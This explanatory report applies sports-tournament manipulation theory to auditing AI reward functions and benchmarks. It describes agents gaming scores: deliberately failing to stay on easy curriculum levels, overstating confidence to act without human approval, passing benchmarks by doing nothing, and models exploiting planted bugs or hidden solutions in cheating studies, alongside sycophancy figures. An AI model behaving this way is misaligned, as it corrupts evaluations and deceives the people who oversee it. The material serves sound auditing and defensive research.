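In 2012, 52 of the 53 member countries of UEFA, European football's governing body, used some version of the league-and-cup system. Most of them gave a place to the losing cup finalist if the cup winner reached the Champions League through the league. In Russia, the top two league teams went to the Champions League, and the next three teams and the cup winner went to the Europa League, the second-tier competition. If the cup winner finished in the top two, the losing finalist got its cup place. If the cup winner finished third to fifth, the sixth team in the league got that place.

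On 8 May 2012, each team had one league match left, and Dynamo Moscow were to play Rubin Kazan in the cup final the next day. Dagaev and Sonin suppose that Dynamo win the cup and beat Kuban in the league, and that Rubin draw with CSKA. Lokomotiv Moscow against Spartak Moscow then decides the remaining places. (Anzhi's match against Zenit cannot affect them.)

| Team | If Lokomotiv win | If they draw | If Lokomotiv lose |
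|---|---|---|---|
| Zenit | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Dynamo | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| CSKA | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Spartak | 72 | 73 | 75 |
| Anzhi | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Lokomotiv | 69 | 67 | 66 |
| Rubin | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Kuban | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Dynamo's final position | 2nd | 2nd | 3rd |
| Last Europa League place | Rubin | Rubin | Lokomotiv |

The number of wins breaks ties on points, which puts Dynamo above CSKA and Lokomotiv above Rubin. Lokomotiv finish sixth whatever happens. If they lose, Spartak move up to second and Dynamo drop to third, so the spare place goes to Lokomotiv, as the sixth team, instead of the losing finalist.

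Rubin won the cup, so the situation never arose. *Misaligned incentives in sports* (Csató and Ilyin, 2025) describes a Dutch league match in the same month in which losing to Feyenoord was better for Heerenveen than drawing. *World Cup football and game theory* (Dagaev and Sonin, 2013) reports UEFA's September 2013 announcement that, from 2015, losing finalists would no longer receive a place under any circumstances.

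### Comparing teams from different groups

Bulgaria's reason to draw with Luxembourg came from the discard rule used to compare runners-up from different groups. Csató gives conditions under which such a comparison is safe. They assume that the group tables and the comparison are both monotone and that the same number of matches counts for every team compared. Each group then has to meet at least one of these conditions:

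- No team from the group enters the comparison.
- The organiser fixes in advance which opponents count.
- The choice of matches depends only on the final group order. All or none of a team's matches against higher-placed teams count, and all or none of those against lower-placed teams.

The last condition works because conceding more goals never moves a team ahead of another in its group, so every team that was above it stays above it. If it still finishes second, the same team is above it and the same teams are below it, so the same matches count.

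Csató's other theorem covers unsafe rules. If the comparison affects who qualifies, the choice of matches depends only on the final order, and only some of the matches against higher-placed or lower-placed teams count, then the system is open to manipulation. For the runner-up in a group of four, there are seven possible rules:

| Opponents whose matches count | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 1st only | Safe |
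| 3rd only | Unsafe |
| 4th only | Unsafe |
| 3rd and 4th | Safe |
| 1st and 4th | Unsafe |
| 1st and 3rd | Unsafe |
| All | Safe |

One of Csató's examples shows how a rule that ignores matches against the fourth-placed team fails. Four teams play each other twice and finish in the order A with 13 points, B with 11, D with 5 and C with 4. B took 4 of its points from A, 1 from D and 6 from C. The organiser ignores the matches against C, which leaves B with 5 points for the comparison.

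Now suppose B loses its home match against C instead of winning it. B drops to 8 points but stays second, and C climbs to 7 and overtakes D. The organiser now ignores the matches against D and counts those against C, which gave B 3 points. B's total for the comparison rises from 5 to 7.

Csató supports the theorem on unsafe rules with examples from a group of four rather than a formal proof, and notes that the examples extend to other group sizes and finishing positions. An auditor who rejects a rule on this basis should still construct a case where that particular rule fails. The theorem on safe rules uses a definition of a monotone table that concerns only points and leaves the tie-breaks open. A table that broke ties in favour of the team with more goals conceded would satisfy the definition and still reward an own goal, so the auditor has to check the tie-breaks separately.

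Some rules fit neither theorem because the choice of matches depends on something other than the final order. For example, an organiser might count only the runner-up's matches against the group winner, but switch to its matches against the bottom team if that team has lost every match. Csató shows that this rule is safe because, when the switch happens, the runner-up already has maximum points from the matches that count. Another rule with a similar exception is unsafe. For rules like these, the auditor has to search for a bad result instead of relying on the theorems.

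Csató classified 15 European qualifying competitions for the World Cups and European Championships from 1990 to 2018. The qualifiers for the World Cups of 1998, 2006, 2010, 2014 and 2018 and the European Championships of 1996, 2000, 2012 and 2016 failed. All nine ignored matches against teams at the bottom of their groups, and the other six ignored no matches.

Organisers usually discard matches because their groups differ in size. By 2018 this reason no longer applied, because the late entry of Gibraltar and Kosovo had brought every group up to six teams, but UEFA kept the rule to offset any imbalance the late entries had caused. Csató's group model did not cover the format used in qualifying for the 2020 European Championship. That format amounted to two parallel round-robins, however, so Dagaev and Sonin's theorem applied and showed that it was open to manipulation.

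### Tournaments with several stages

In many tournaments, including the Olympic badminton, the top two teams in each group advance. Pauly (2014), in *Can strategizing in round-robin subtournaments be avoided?*, proves that no design with this format can be strategy-proof and also meet a set of reasonable side-constraints. Vong (2017), in *Strategic manipulation in tournament games*, shows that in a general multi-stage tournament, full effort is an equilibrium and no equilibrium ranking is open to manipulation if and only if just the top-ranked player advances from each group. The incentive to manipulate arises even when players gain nothing by saving effort.

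In these results, better prospects are enough to give a player a reason to lose, so far more tournaments count as flawed than under the strict definition. *A paradox of tournament seeding* (Csató, 2022) also points out that Vong's proof assumes a bracket fixed in advance. With such a bracket, a player may know, for instance, that finishing higher leads to a group where elimination is certain. If the organiser draws the next stage by lot, players know much less about whom they will meet.

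A random draw can still give a team a reason to lose if past performance decides the seeding. Organisers often sort the qualified teams into pots by past record and draw one team from each pot into every group, so a team in a higher pot avoids the other strong teams in that pot. Suppose team A has already qualified, and teams B and C are competing for the last place. B has a better past record than A, and C has a worse one. A is seeded higher if C qualifies instead of B, and A may be able to help C qualify by losing to it.

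Csató illustrates this with the 2018 World Cup, where teams were assigned to pots by world ranking. If a few other results had been different, Uruguay, ranked 17th, would have been the best team in the third pot. If Uruguay had then lost 2–1 to Paraguay instead of winning 2–1, Paraguay would have finished above Peru in the South American qualifiers. Peru, ranked 10th, would have missed the tournament, and Uruguay would have moved into the second pot. At the actual tournament, seven of the eight teams in the second pot reached the knockout stage, compared with two of the eight in the third.

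According to Csató, seeding of this kind is safe if only one team qualifies or if all of them do, and organisers can also change how they calculate the seeds. Knockout seeding has a related problem. In *The "No Justice in the Universe" Phenomenon*, Hegarty, Martinsson and Wedin start from Allen Schwenk's finding that a clearly better player can be less likely to win a seeded knockout than a worse one. They note that if a preliminary event decides the seeds, a player may therefore have an interest in playing it dishonestly.

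Other tournaments carry some results forward. In European championship handball, teams that advance from the same preliminary group into the same main group don't play each other again, because their earlier result still counts. Csató (2022), in *How to design a multi-stage tournament when some results are carried over?*, describes how this rule affected Poland in January 2014. Three of the four teams in the group would advance, and Poland, having lost to Serbia and France, had to beat Russia in their last match to advance.

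Poland, Russia and Serbia would all have two points if Serbia then lost to France, and goal difference in the matches between the three would decide which of them was eliminated. If Poland beat Russia by one or two goals, Russia would advance with Poland, and Poland would carry forward the two points from that win. If Poland won by four or more, Serbia would advance instead, and Poland would carry forward no points because they had lost to Serbia. (After a three-goal win, the number of goals scored would matter.) In every scenario, a big win was no better for Poland than a small one.

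Poland led 23–18 in the 52nd minute and won 24–22. Serbia lost to France and was eliminated. Csató says only that the incentive perhaps influenced events, but the rule was faulty even if the Polish players never thought about the incentive.

Csató proves that any tournament is unsafe if two teams from the same preliminary group can enter the same main group with their result carried forward while another team from their group does not join them. A tournament is safe if teams from the same preliminary group always go to different main groups, or if the whole group moves on together. In both safe cases, no team can choose which of its earlier results will count by influencing who advances.

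### The Champions League after 2024

UEFA changed the Champions League again for the 2024/25 season, and Csató and Ilyin found that the problem of vacant places had returned. The two countries whose clubs did best in Europe the season before now each receive an extra place, which goes to the highest team in the national league that has not already qualified. The trophy holder also qualifies automatically. Under the regulations, UEFA fills any place the holder vacates before awarding the extra places.

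Germany had four regular Champions League places and one extra place for 2024/25. Before the last round of the 2023/24 German season, Eintracht Frankfurt were sixth, and Borussia Dortmund had reached the Champions League final. If Dortmund came fifth and won the final, they would qualify as holders, and the extra place would pass to the team in sixth. If they came fourth and won, their vacant regular place would go to the Ukrainian champions, Shakhtar Donetsk, and RB Leipzig, in fifth, would take the extra place. Frankfurt therefore needed Dortmund to finish fifth, and their own last match was against Leipzig, Dortmund's rivals for fourth.

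In reality, Dortmund were already sure of fifth place, so Frankfurt had nothing to gain by losing. To show how close the league had come to giving Frankfurt a reason to lose, Csató and Ilyin changed one earlier result, turning Dortmund's 3–2 defeat by Hoffenheim into a 4–3 win. Dortmund would then have entered the last round one point behind Leipzig, and Frankfurt would have been certain to finish sixth. Losing to Leipzig would have preserved Frankfurt's chance of a place without affecting their league position.

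Dagaev and Sonin's theorem doesn't cover this system, so Csató and Ilyin built their own model. But Dagaev and Sonin's advice to fill vacant places from the league table would have prevented the problem. Csató and Ilyin list four flaws that vacant places have caused in UEFA's club competitions since 2009, three of which appeared after Dagaev and Sonin circulated their paper in 2013. An auditor who knew to look for vacant places would have had good reason to examine the new rules, even without a theorem that fitted them exactly.

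### Warning signs in reward functions and scoring rules

The theorems suggest five features to look for. Each has a counterpart in the ways people train and evaluate AI systems.

| Warning sign | Example in sport | Where to look in AI training or evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Discards that depend on results | Comparisons of runners-up | Voided runs, and tasks filtered out after the scores are in |
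| Places vacated by others | League and cup qualification | Contests with several tracks and one prize per entrant |
| Results carried forward | Main rounds in handball | Staged evaluations that keep some earlier results |
| Seeding by past performance | World Cup pots | Tiered test sets, where an earlier score sets the difficulty |
| Later stages that favour a lower place | Olympic badminton | Curricula that move a successful agent to harder tasks |

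Discards are the easiest to find. If an evaluator voids runs that time out, an agent may do better by timing out than by finishing with a wrong answer. Filtering can cause the same problem as the comparison of runners-up. Suppose five agents attempt three tasks, P, Q and R, and the evaluator drops the task with the lowest average score because it may be broken. One agent scores 80 on P, 50 on Q and 70 on R. The averages across all five agents are 40 on P, 42 on Q and 60 on R, so the evaluator drops P, and the agent averages 60 on the other two tasks. If the agent instead scores 30 on Q, the average for Q falls to 38, the evaluator drops Q instead of P, and the agent's average rises to 75.

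Choosing the tasks in advance removes this incentive, just as fixing the discarded opponents does in Csató's theorem. But some discards that depend on results are harmless. If an evaluator drops each agent's lowest score out of ten, the sum of the other nine can never fall when one of the ten scores rises. A discard that depends on results is therefore a warning sign, and the auditor still has to check whether an agent can gain from a worse result.

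Tiered test sets can reward failure if the final score ignores difficulty. Suppose agents that do well on a first set of tasks get a hard second set, the others get an easy one, and the final score is the share of the second set solved. An agent that would solve 80 percent of the easy set and 50 percent of the hard one scores higher by doing poorly on the first set.

A curriculum, which trains an agent on progressively harder tasks, can also reward deliberate failure. Suppose an agent moves up once it succeeds in eight out of ten attempts, and every success earns one point. If it can succeed 90 percent of the time at the easy level but only 40 percent at the hard one, it earns more by limiting itself to seven successes in ten and staying at the easy level. Whether training would produce this behaviour depends on how the designer adds up the reward. If training treats every attempt separately,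 a success is not penalised for leading to harder tasks. The risk is greater when the reward is totalled across several levels, or when the agent can read the promotion rule and reason about it. Any rule that imposes restrictions above a certain score has the same structure, because it gives the agent or its developer a reason to stay below that score.

Research on sports tournaments applies more directly to AI systems that use actual tournaments. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) describes a league and playoffs between agents trained to play a card game. In 15 percent of the possible trios from the top 20 agents, A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. If such a league carried forward results between the agents that survived a first stage, an agent would have Poland's problem, because it would benefit if the rivals it had beaten survived with it. Switching the ranking from single games to whole matches moved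 23 of 50 agents by two or more places.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, use a knockout to produce the reward itself. They train language-model agents on open-ended tasks, such as planning a trip, that have no single right answer. The agent makes several attempts at each request, and a language model judges them in pairs. Each attempt is first compared with a reference attempt to determine its seed. The attempts then enter a knockout in which the top seed meets the bottom one, and those that survive longer rank higher. Zhang and colleagues found that this ranks attempts almost as accurately as comparing every pair, with far fewer comparisons.

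The preliminary comparison against the reference sets the seeds. With eight attempts, the seventh seed meets the second and the sixth meets the third. If the strongest attempt is seeded only third, an attempt that improves from seventh to sixth has to face it in the first round. A better showing against the reference can therefore lead to a lower reward. But all the attempts come from the same policy, which has no incentive to make a particular one win, so occasional bad seeding mostly adds noise to the training. A consistent seeding error would be worse, because training would keep favouring the same weaker behaviour.

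### Where the transfer stops

Most of the sports theorems rely on matches in which one side gains when the other loses. B could help A win a tournament because losing to A gave A three points. In a benchmark where each agent works alone and is scored separately, failing a task adds nothing to anyone else's score and cannot change the order of two rivals. If a contest with several tracks scores its entrants this way, the flaw Dagaev and Sonin identified disappears even when vacant prizes pass to the runner-up. If the benchmark filters tasks by average score, one agent's failure can affect its rivals again, because it can change which tasks count for everybody.

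An ordinary reward function involves no rivals competing for a limited number of places, so the sports theorems don't prove that discards, tiers or promotions based on the agent's own results are unsafe. An auditor can still look for these features, but showing that one is unsafe takes a separate argument or a pair of trajectories in which the worse one gets more reward.

Some structural theorems also apply to AI scoring itself. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that states how confident it is before acting and may act without human approval if its stated confidence is high enough. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the agent earns the best expected score only by stating its confidence honestly. Lovén and colleagues prove that adding a reward for autonomy that varies with the stated confidence removes this property.

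The Brier score, a common rule of this kind, penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. If the true chance of success is p, stating r rather than p raises the expected penalty by (r − p)². Suppose the agent must state at least 0.8 to be allowed to act alone, and its true chance of success is 0.7. Stating 0.8 adds 0.1², or 0.01, to its expected penalty, so the agent gains by overstating whenever being allowed to act is worth more than 0.01 to it. The scoring rule and the approval threshold each look sensible alone, but the auditor can find the flaw by reading how the designer combined them.

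All of these theorems require a finite set of written provisions and apply only to the part of the system those provisions describe. The sports theorems start from the final score of each match, so an auditor who checked only the table used in the 1994 Caribbean group would have missed the extra-time rule. In reinforcement learning, the corresponding parts are the simulator and the program that checks the agent's work, which also need an audit.

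A learned reward model has no written rules to inspect. Developers train it, usually as a neural network, to predict which behaviour people would prefer, and what it rewards depends on millions of numerical weights. An auditor can't find a discard rule or a vacant place by reading those weights, so they have to give the model pairs of behaviours already ranked by which is worse and see which one it scores higher. The code around the model does contain written rules for combining scores, dropping attempts and moving the agent to harder tasks, and an auditor can check these in the same way as a tournament's regulations.

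## Searching for a case where the worse result pays

Theorems help an auditor decide which rules to suspect, but one concrete case is enough to prove a rule flawed, and anyone with the regulations can check it by hand.

### Building a case by hand

A good model is Bulgaria's match in Luxembourg in the 2018 World Cup qualifiers, where a 1–1 draw served Bulgaria better than a 1–0 win. Csató chose the scores of the group's last six matches so that three conditions held:

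1. The worse result improves the team's record in the comparison between groups.
2. The team keeps its place in its own group.
3. The better record changes what the team gets, in this case a play-off place instead of elimination.

Bulgaria's draw meets all three conditions. Bulgaria's counted points rise from 12 to 13 because Belarus finishes last instead of Luxembourg. It stays second, level with Sweden on points and goal difference but ahead on goals scored. It also moves from ninth to fifth among the runners-up, which eliminates Slovakia. The last condition, that the worse result changes who qualifies, is easy to forget. A real situation in the qualifiers for the 1996 European Championship met the other two conditions but not this one.

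These conditions also explain why some of the invented scores are so strange. With two rounds left, Bulgaria had 12 points and Sweden had 16. A win over France and a draw with Luxembourg would take Bulgaria only to 16, so Sweden had to lose both its matches and Bulgaria had to overtake it on goal difference. Sweden's goal difference was +11 and Bulgaria's was −4, so the margins of Bulgaria's win and Sweden's two defeats had to add up to at least 15 goals. Csató used an 8–0 win over France and defeats for Sweden by 4–0 and 3–0.

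The proof doesn't need those scores to be likely, only possible under the regulations.

The same table contains a much less extreme case. Suppose that Bulgaria beats France 1–0, Sweden draws 0–0 with Luxembourg, Belarus draws 0–0 with the Netherlands, France beats Belarus 1–0 and the Netherlands beat Sweden 1–0. Bulgaria then wins in Luxembourg either way, and only whether it concedes a goal varies.

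| | Bulgaria wins 4–0 | Bulgaria wins 4–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria in its group | 2nd, 18 points | 2nd, 18 points |
| Luxembourg | 6 points, goal difference −14 | 6 points, goal difference −13, 8 goals scored |
| Belarus | 6 points, goal difference −13 | 6 points, goal difference −13, 4 goals scored |
| Bottom team in the group | Luxembourg | Belarus |
| Bulgaria's counted points | 12 | 15 |
| Place among the nine runners-up | 9th | 3rd |

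A team leading 4–0 would go from elimination to a comfortable play-off place by letting in one goal, because the organisers would then discard a win and a defeat against Belarus instead of two wins against Luxembourg. Csató's scores have to be extreme only because he assumed that Bulgaria drew. The first case an auditor finds that proves a rule flawed may be much less likely than others, so the auditor has good reason to keep looking.

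### Searching every result

A computer can search for such cases. In Bulgaria's group, six matches remained. If no team scores more than four goals, each match has 25 possible scores, so the five matches other than Bulgaria's in Luxembourg have 25⁵, or about 9.8 million, combinations. For each combination, the program works out Bulgaria's allocation for every score in Luxembourg and reports any case in which conceding more goals improves it. A laptop can easily run this search, which would find the case in which Bulgaria gets a better allocation by winning 4–1 than by winning 4–0.

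A search with scores capped at four goals would not find Csató's draw, because three winning margins of four goals add up to only 12. An auditor who used that cap and searched only for wins that should have been draws would have found nothing and might have approved the rule.

The number of possible outcomes grows quickly with the number of matches. A group of four teams that play each other once has six matches and 729 combinations of wins, draws and defeats. A group of six that play each other twice has 30 matches and about 200 trillion combinations, even without counting goals. Auditors can keep the search manageable by using a smaller group, or by fixing the early results and searching only the last rounds, when a team is most likely to know what result it needs.

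An auditor can answer some questions without listing every combination. Suppose a coalition of players wants a particular player to win a knockout cup, and everyone knows who would win each match if both sides tried. The auditor can work up the bracket, listing each match's possible winners and the fewest games the coalition would have to throw to produce each one. Each list depends only on the two lists below it. *Manipulating Tournaments in Cup and Round Robin Competitions* (Russell and Walsh, 2009) proves that a computer can find the smallest number of thrown games in polynomial time for both cups and round-robins, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of players.

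Russell and van Beek give an example with 16 players in *Detecting Manipulation in Cup and Round Robin Sports Competitions*. If everyone tried to win, player 9 would win the cup by beating player 1 in the final, but players 13 and 16 want player 1 to win. Only player 14 can beat player 9, so player 13 deliberately loses to player 14 in the first round, and player 16 does the same in the second. Player 14 then beats player 9 in the semi-final and loses the final to player 1.

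Russell and van Beek then run this kind of calculation in reverse, starting from the results of a finished competition and a list of upsets (matches that the expected winner lost). Their algorithm looks for groups of teams whose upsets fit, round by round, a plan that throws as few games as possible. They assume that conspirators follow such a plan because each extra thrown game raises the risk of getting caught.

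Russell and van Beek tested the algorithm on simulated cups modelled on American college basketball, 1,000 with a hidden coalition and 1,000 with only chance upsets. Its accuracy rose from 77 percent for cups of 16 teams to 94 percent for cups of 256. In the largest cups with a real coalition, the algorithm sometimes also named hundreds or thousands of innocent groups, so they ranked the suspects by how surprising their defeats were. The real coalition was among the top 20 suspects in every 16-team cup and in 87 percent of the 256-team ones. In round-robins, accuracy was between 88 and 100 percent, with few false suspects. These figures probably overstate how well the algorithm would work on real tournaments, because the simulated conspirators followed exactly the kind of plan it looks for. Russell and van Beek suggest using it to decide which matches to investigate, which is part of the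 later step of examining the record of play.

### When the search becomes hard

The fast methods for cups rely on knowing who would win each honest match. If only the probability of each result is known, and the coalition can change its plan after every round, a complete plan needs an instruction for every set of players who might advance. A cup with 64 players has 32 first-round matches, and so more than four billion possible second rounds.

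Chaudhary, Molter and Zehavi (2024) studied this version in *Adaptive Manipulation for Coalitions in Knockout Tournaments*. They proved that deciding whether a coalition can raise its favourite's chance of winning above a given threshold is at least as hard as any problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a family of problem classes that starts with P and NP and extends to harder ones. The problem is NP-hard even if the coalition has to fix its plan before the tournament, and so is working out only what to do in the current round. Nobody knows a method that solves problems like these quickly on every input, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

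The difficulty comes from large coalitions. Chaudhary and colleagues also give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for a coalition of any fixed size, although the exponent grows with the coalition's size. An auditor can therefore search for a single team that gains by losing in polynomial time, at least in a knockout.

Computational hardness gives only weak protection against manipulation, although researchers have sometimes treated it as a defence. Hardness results are about worst-case inputs, so a particular tournament may still be easy to analyse. Players may also notice an opportunity without analysing anything, as the Barbadians did.

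### Trivial agents

An auditor can list the plausible scores of a match, but not all the ways an agent might behave when it may take thousands of actions. It makes sense to start with the easiest search, which is to write a few scripts that obviously don't do the task and check their scores.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents in airline and retail settings. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer might ask for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the booking, read the rules and refuse. The scoring program checks that the database has not changed, so an agent that does nothing also passes.

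| Agent | Airline tasks passed | Retail tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Script that does nothing | 38% | 6% |
| Script that outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |
| Agent based on GPT-4o | 35% | not given |

Doing nothing only ties with a correct refusal on a single impossible task, but over the whole airline set it scored higher than an agent that was trying to help customers. Any ranking of customer-service behaviour would put "ignores every customer" below "tries to help", so the scoring rule fails. The script that output all the data scored slightly higher still, because a few tasks only required the reply to contain a certain piece of text.

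Zhu and colleagues included this test in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. Task validity means an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means a passing score indicates that the agent succeeded. The reporting part includes an item for publishing the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, problems with outcome validity in seven and gaps in the reporting of all ten. The developers of prominent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, WebArena and MLE-bench, had not reported any trivial agent's score.

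In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in their own checklist. They recommend running an agent that gives empty responses on every task and treating any score above zero as a flaw. They also warn evaluators against silently leaving crashed tasks out of the total. Leaving them out is a discard rule that an agent can easily exploit. An agent that solves 40 of 100 tasks and crashes on 20 of the others scores 50 percent instead of 40.

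An auditor can test a reward function the same way, by scripting policies that stand still, repeat one action, act at random or end the episode as soon as possible. In the earlier crash example, two short runs, one that crashed immediately and one that drove to the goal, would have exposed the flaw before any training.

Trivial agents find only flaws that pay without any skill, however. A do-nothing script would never have discovered the lagoon in the boat race.

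### Exhaustive search in small environments

In a small enough simulated environment, an auditor can find the best possible return exactly. For example, if an agent can move in four directions for up to 20 steps on a grid of 100 cells, there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, sequences of moves. Instead of trying them all, the auditor can work backwards from the last step, storing the best return still available from each cell with each number of steps left, which takes about 100 × 20 × 4 = 8,000 small calculations. This is called dynamic programming, and Chaudhary and colleagues use it too, working from the final of a tournament back to the first round.

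The resulting policy shows which behaviour the reward function rewards most. If the policy drives to the goal, that is encouraging, but other bad behaviour may still get a higher return than some good behaviour. To check for this, the auditor can find the highest return of any trajectory that contains the bad behaviour and the lowest return of any acceptable trajectory from the same start. The stored table then also has to record whether the bad behaviour has already happened, which doubles its size. If the first return is no higher than the second, no trajectory with the bad behaviour gets a higher return than an acceptable one from that start. If it is higher, the auditor has a specific pair of trajectories to examine.

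Shrinking a task to make it searchable can hide the flaw. In the crash example, crashing at once returned more than reaching the goal only when the path to the goal was longer than 21 steps. In a ten-step version, reaching the goal returns 1 − 1.0 = 0, which is above the −1.1 for crashing at once. A complete and correct search of that version would find no flaw, even though the full-sized task rewards crashing. Capping football scores carries the same risk. The auditor can reduce it by searching several sizes and tracking the gap between the returns for good and bad behavior. If the gap narrows as the task grows, it may reverse in a larger version.

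### Systems that search for high scores

For large environments, the auditor can give the search to another AI system. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, which has a coding agent seek the highest score it can get on a benchmark without doing the tasks. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and scores an attempt. It then looks for eight recurring types of flaw, such as answers stored where an agent can read them or a scoring program that relies on information the agent can alter. Finally, it builds a working exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point.

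That last stage matters because a suspected flaw is often hard to confirm by argument, whereas anyone can read a score. The exploit is allowed to use only the information and actions available to an ordinary agent during the evaluation. But BenchJack itself can read all the benchmark's code, so it may find loopholes that an ordinary agent would miss.

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks and reported 219 distinct flaws. BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task. Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor guide to how badly a scoring rule fails, because one flaw that affects every task can do more damage than dozens that each affect a single task.

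A learned reward model needs a different kind of search, since it has no written rules to read. In February 2026, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, proposed training one system to exploit the reward model and another to catch it. The reward model stays fixed throughout. The Hacker is a language model trained to maximise roughly

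R + λ log A − β D,

where R is the reward model's score for a response, A is the estimated probability that the response is genuinely good, and D measures how far the Hacker has drifted from its original way of writing. λ and β set the weights. The estimate A comes from the Auditor, a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker therefore gains by finding responses that score highly and look genuine to the Auditor, while the Auditor keeps learning from responses that slip past it.

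The Auditor also needs examples of exploitation to learn from. Beigi and colleagues start with pairs of responses in which people preferred one and rejected the other. For each response from the Hacker, they calculate

S = (1 − C) × G.

G is the Hacker's response's lead in score over the preferred response, divided by the preferred response's lead over the rejected one. C uses the reward model's activations to measure how closely the change from the rejected response to the Hacker's matches the direction of the change from the rejected response to the preferred one. Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, so G is 2. If C is 0.9, the Hacker has mostly gone further in the direction people liked, and S is only 0.2. If C is 0.1, S is 1.8, and the response counts as a likely exploit.

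This is a reasonable guess, but an excellent, unfamiliar answer could also get a high S. Someone auditing a reward model this way should read the Hacker's best responses and compare them with the written ranking of which behaviours are worse.

Beigi and colleagues then used the trained Auditor in ordinary training, multiplying each reward by A raised to a chosen power. For Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, they report these results:

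| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward | Reward adjusted by the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| Average response length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 157 |
| Rate of gaming coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |
| Coding problems solved on hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 38.4% |

Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. The adjustment removed most of the extra sycophancy and length with almost no loss of usefulness, although the model still gamed coding tests far more often than before training. When Beigi and colleagues simply retrained the reward model on the Hacker's responses, the rate of gaming fell from 56.9 to 32.3 percent, which is direct evidence that the Hacker had found real weaknesses. A Hacker trained only on coding also became 22.5 percent more sycophantic,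 so an auditor who finds a weakness in one area should check for it in others.

The adjustment formula can itself favor a suspicious response over a trusted one when rewards are negative. With an exponent of 1, a reward of 4 becomes 0.4 if the Auditor gives the response a 10 percent chance of being genuine, and 3.6 if it gives 90 percent. But a reward of −4 becomes −0.4 at 10 percent and −3.6 at 90 percent, so the suspicious response earns more. Anyone using the formula has to keep the rewards positive.

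### Planting flaws on purpose

A search may find no flaw because the rule is sound or because the searcher missed one. To tell which, an auditor can plant known flaws and count how many the searcher finds.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) used planted opportunities for a related purpose, to measure how often AI agents cheat. They added a simulated file system to 21 text-based games. Depending on the game, the files held a hidden solution, source code with a bug the agent could exploit, the opponent's private instructions or a way to alter what the opponent read. Because the researchers had planted each opportunity themselves, a program could detect its use with certainty, without a person or language model having to judge the agent's intentions.

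They tested 12 models, and the agents used a planted opportunity in an average of 17.2 percent of runs. The average hides large differences:

| Model | Hidden solution | Bug in the code | Reading the opponent's instructions | Altering what the opponent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |
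| Average of all 12 | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% |

GPT-5.4 showed no cheating in the games with a hidden solution, although the solution was available in every one of them. The same model exploited bugs in more than a quarter of runs. So ordinary runs with one model are a poor way to search for flaws, even when the flaws certainly exist.

In further experiments with some of the models, Roth and colleagues found conditions that made exploits more common. For most models and games, the rate rose as the task became harder. Agents that remembered earlier games often played several before they first cheated, but after that they almost always cheated again. An auditor should therefore include difficult versions of a task and let the agent make repeated attempts with its memory intact. Explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the rate but did not bring it to zero, so an auditor has reason to leave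 out such instructions during a search.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies a similar method to tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The method cannot cover every kind of flaw. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that test designers cannot plant the opportunity to invent a reference, because any model asked for sources already has it. A program inside the test environment also cannot tell whether a reference is real, because that requires searching the published literature.

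### When the search finds nothing

If a complete search finds no case where a worse result helps, it proves that none exists within the range searched. For example, an auditor might show that no team in a four-team group can gain by conceding more goals, as long as no side scores more than four. The auditor then has to say that larger scores are untested or find an argument that covers them.

An incomplete search gives weaker evidence, and that evidence can go out of date. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported finding no vulnerabilities in the implementation of SWE-bench Verified or MLE-bench. Less than a year later, BenchJack had exploits that worked on at least 90 percent of the tasks in each. The earlier reviewers had examined the benchmarks carefully but had not used an agent to build and run attacks.

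If 300 independent attempts to find an exploit all fail, the chance of success per attempt is probably below 1 percent, since a 1 percent chance would produce 300 failures in a row only about 5 percent of the time. This estimate applies only to the same system with the same instructions and budget. A stronger system might succeed on its first attempt, which is why *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) tests repaired scoring programs against stronger agents that played no part in the repair.

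An auditor can test a search by planting flaws and counting how many it finds. If it finds 15 of 20, it has roughly a one in four chance of missing a real flaw of similar difficulty. If it finds only two, finding no real flaws is very weak evidence that none exist. The estimate is too optimistic if the planted flaws are easier to find than real ones, so the auditor should vary the type and difficulty of the planted flaws.

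People or models who judge whether behaviour counts as an exploit also make mistakes, so readers need the auditor to state whether a reported rate is a lower or an upper bound. Ren and colleagues, in a study Naboulsi describes, present their rates as lower bounds because the detector missed 39 percent of the hacks that experts had confirmed. Naboulsi's own detector sometimes failed to confirm that genuine references existed, so the affected rates are upper bounds.

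The coverage report should be specific enough for someone else to repeat the search and extend it:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The behaviours compared | Conceding extra goals, with all other results fixed |
| The limits of the search | Last two rounds only, at most four goals per team |
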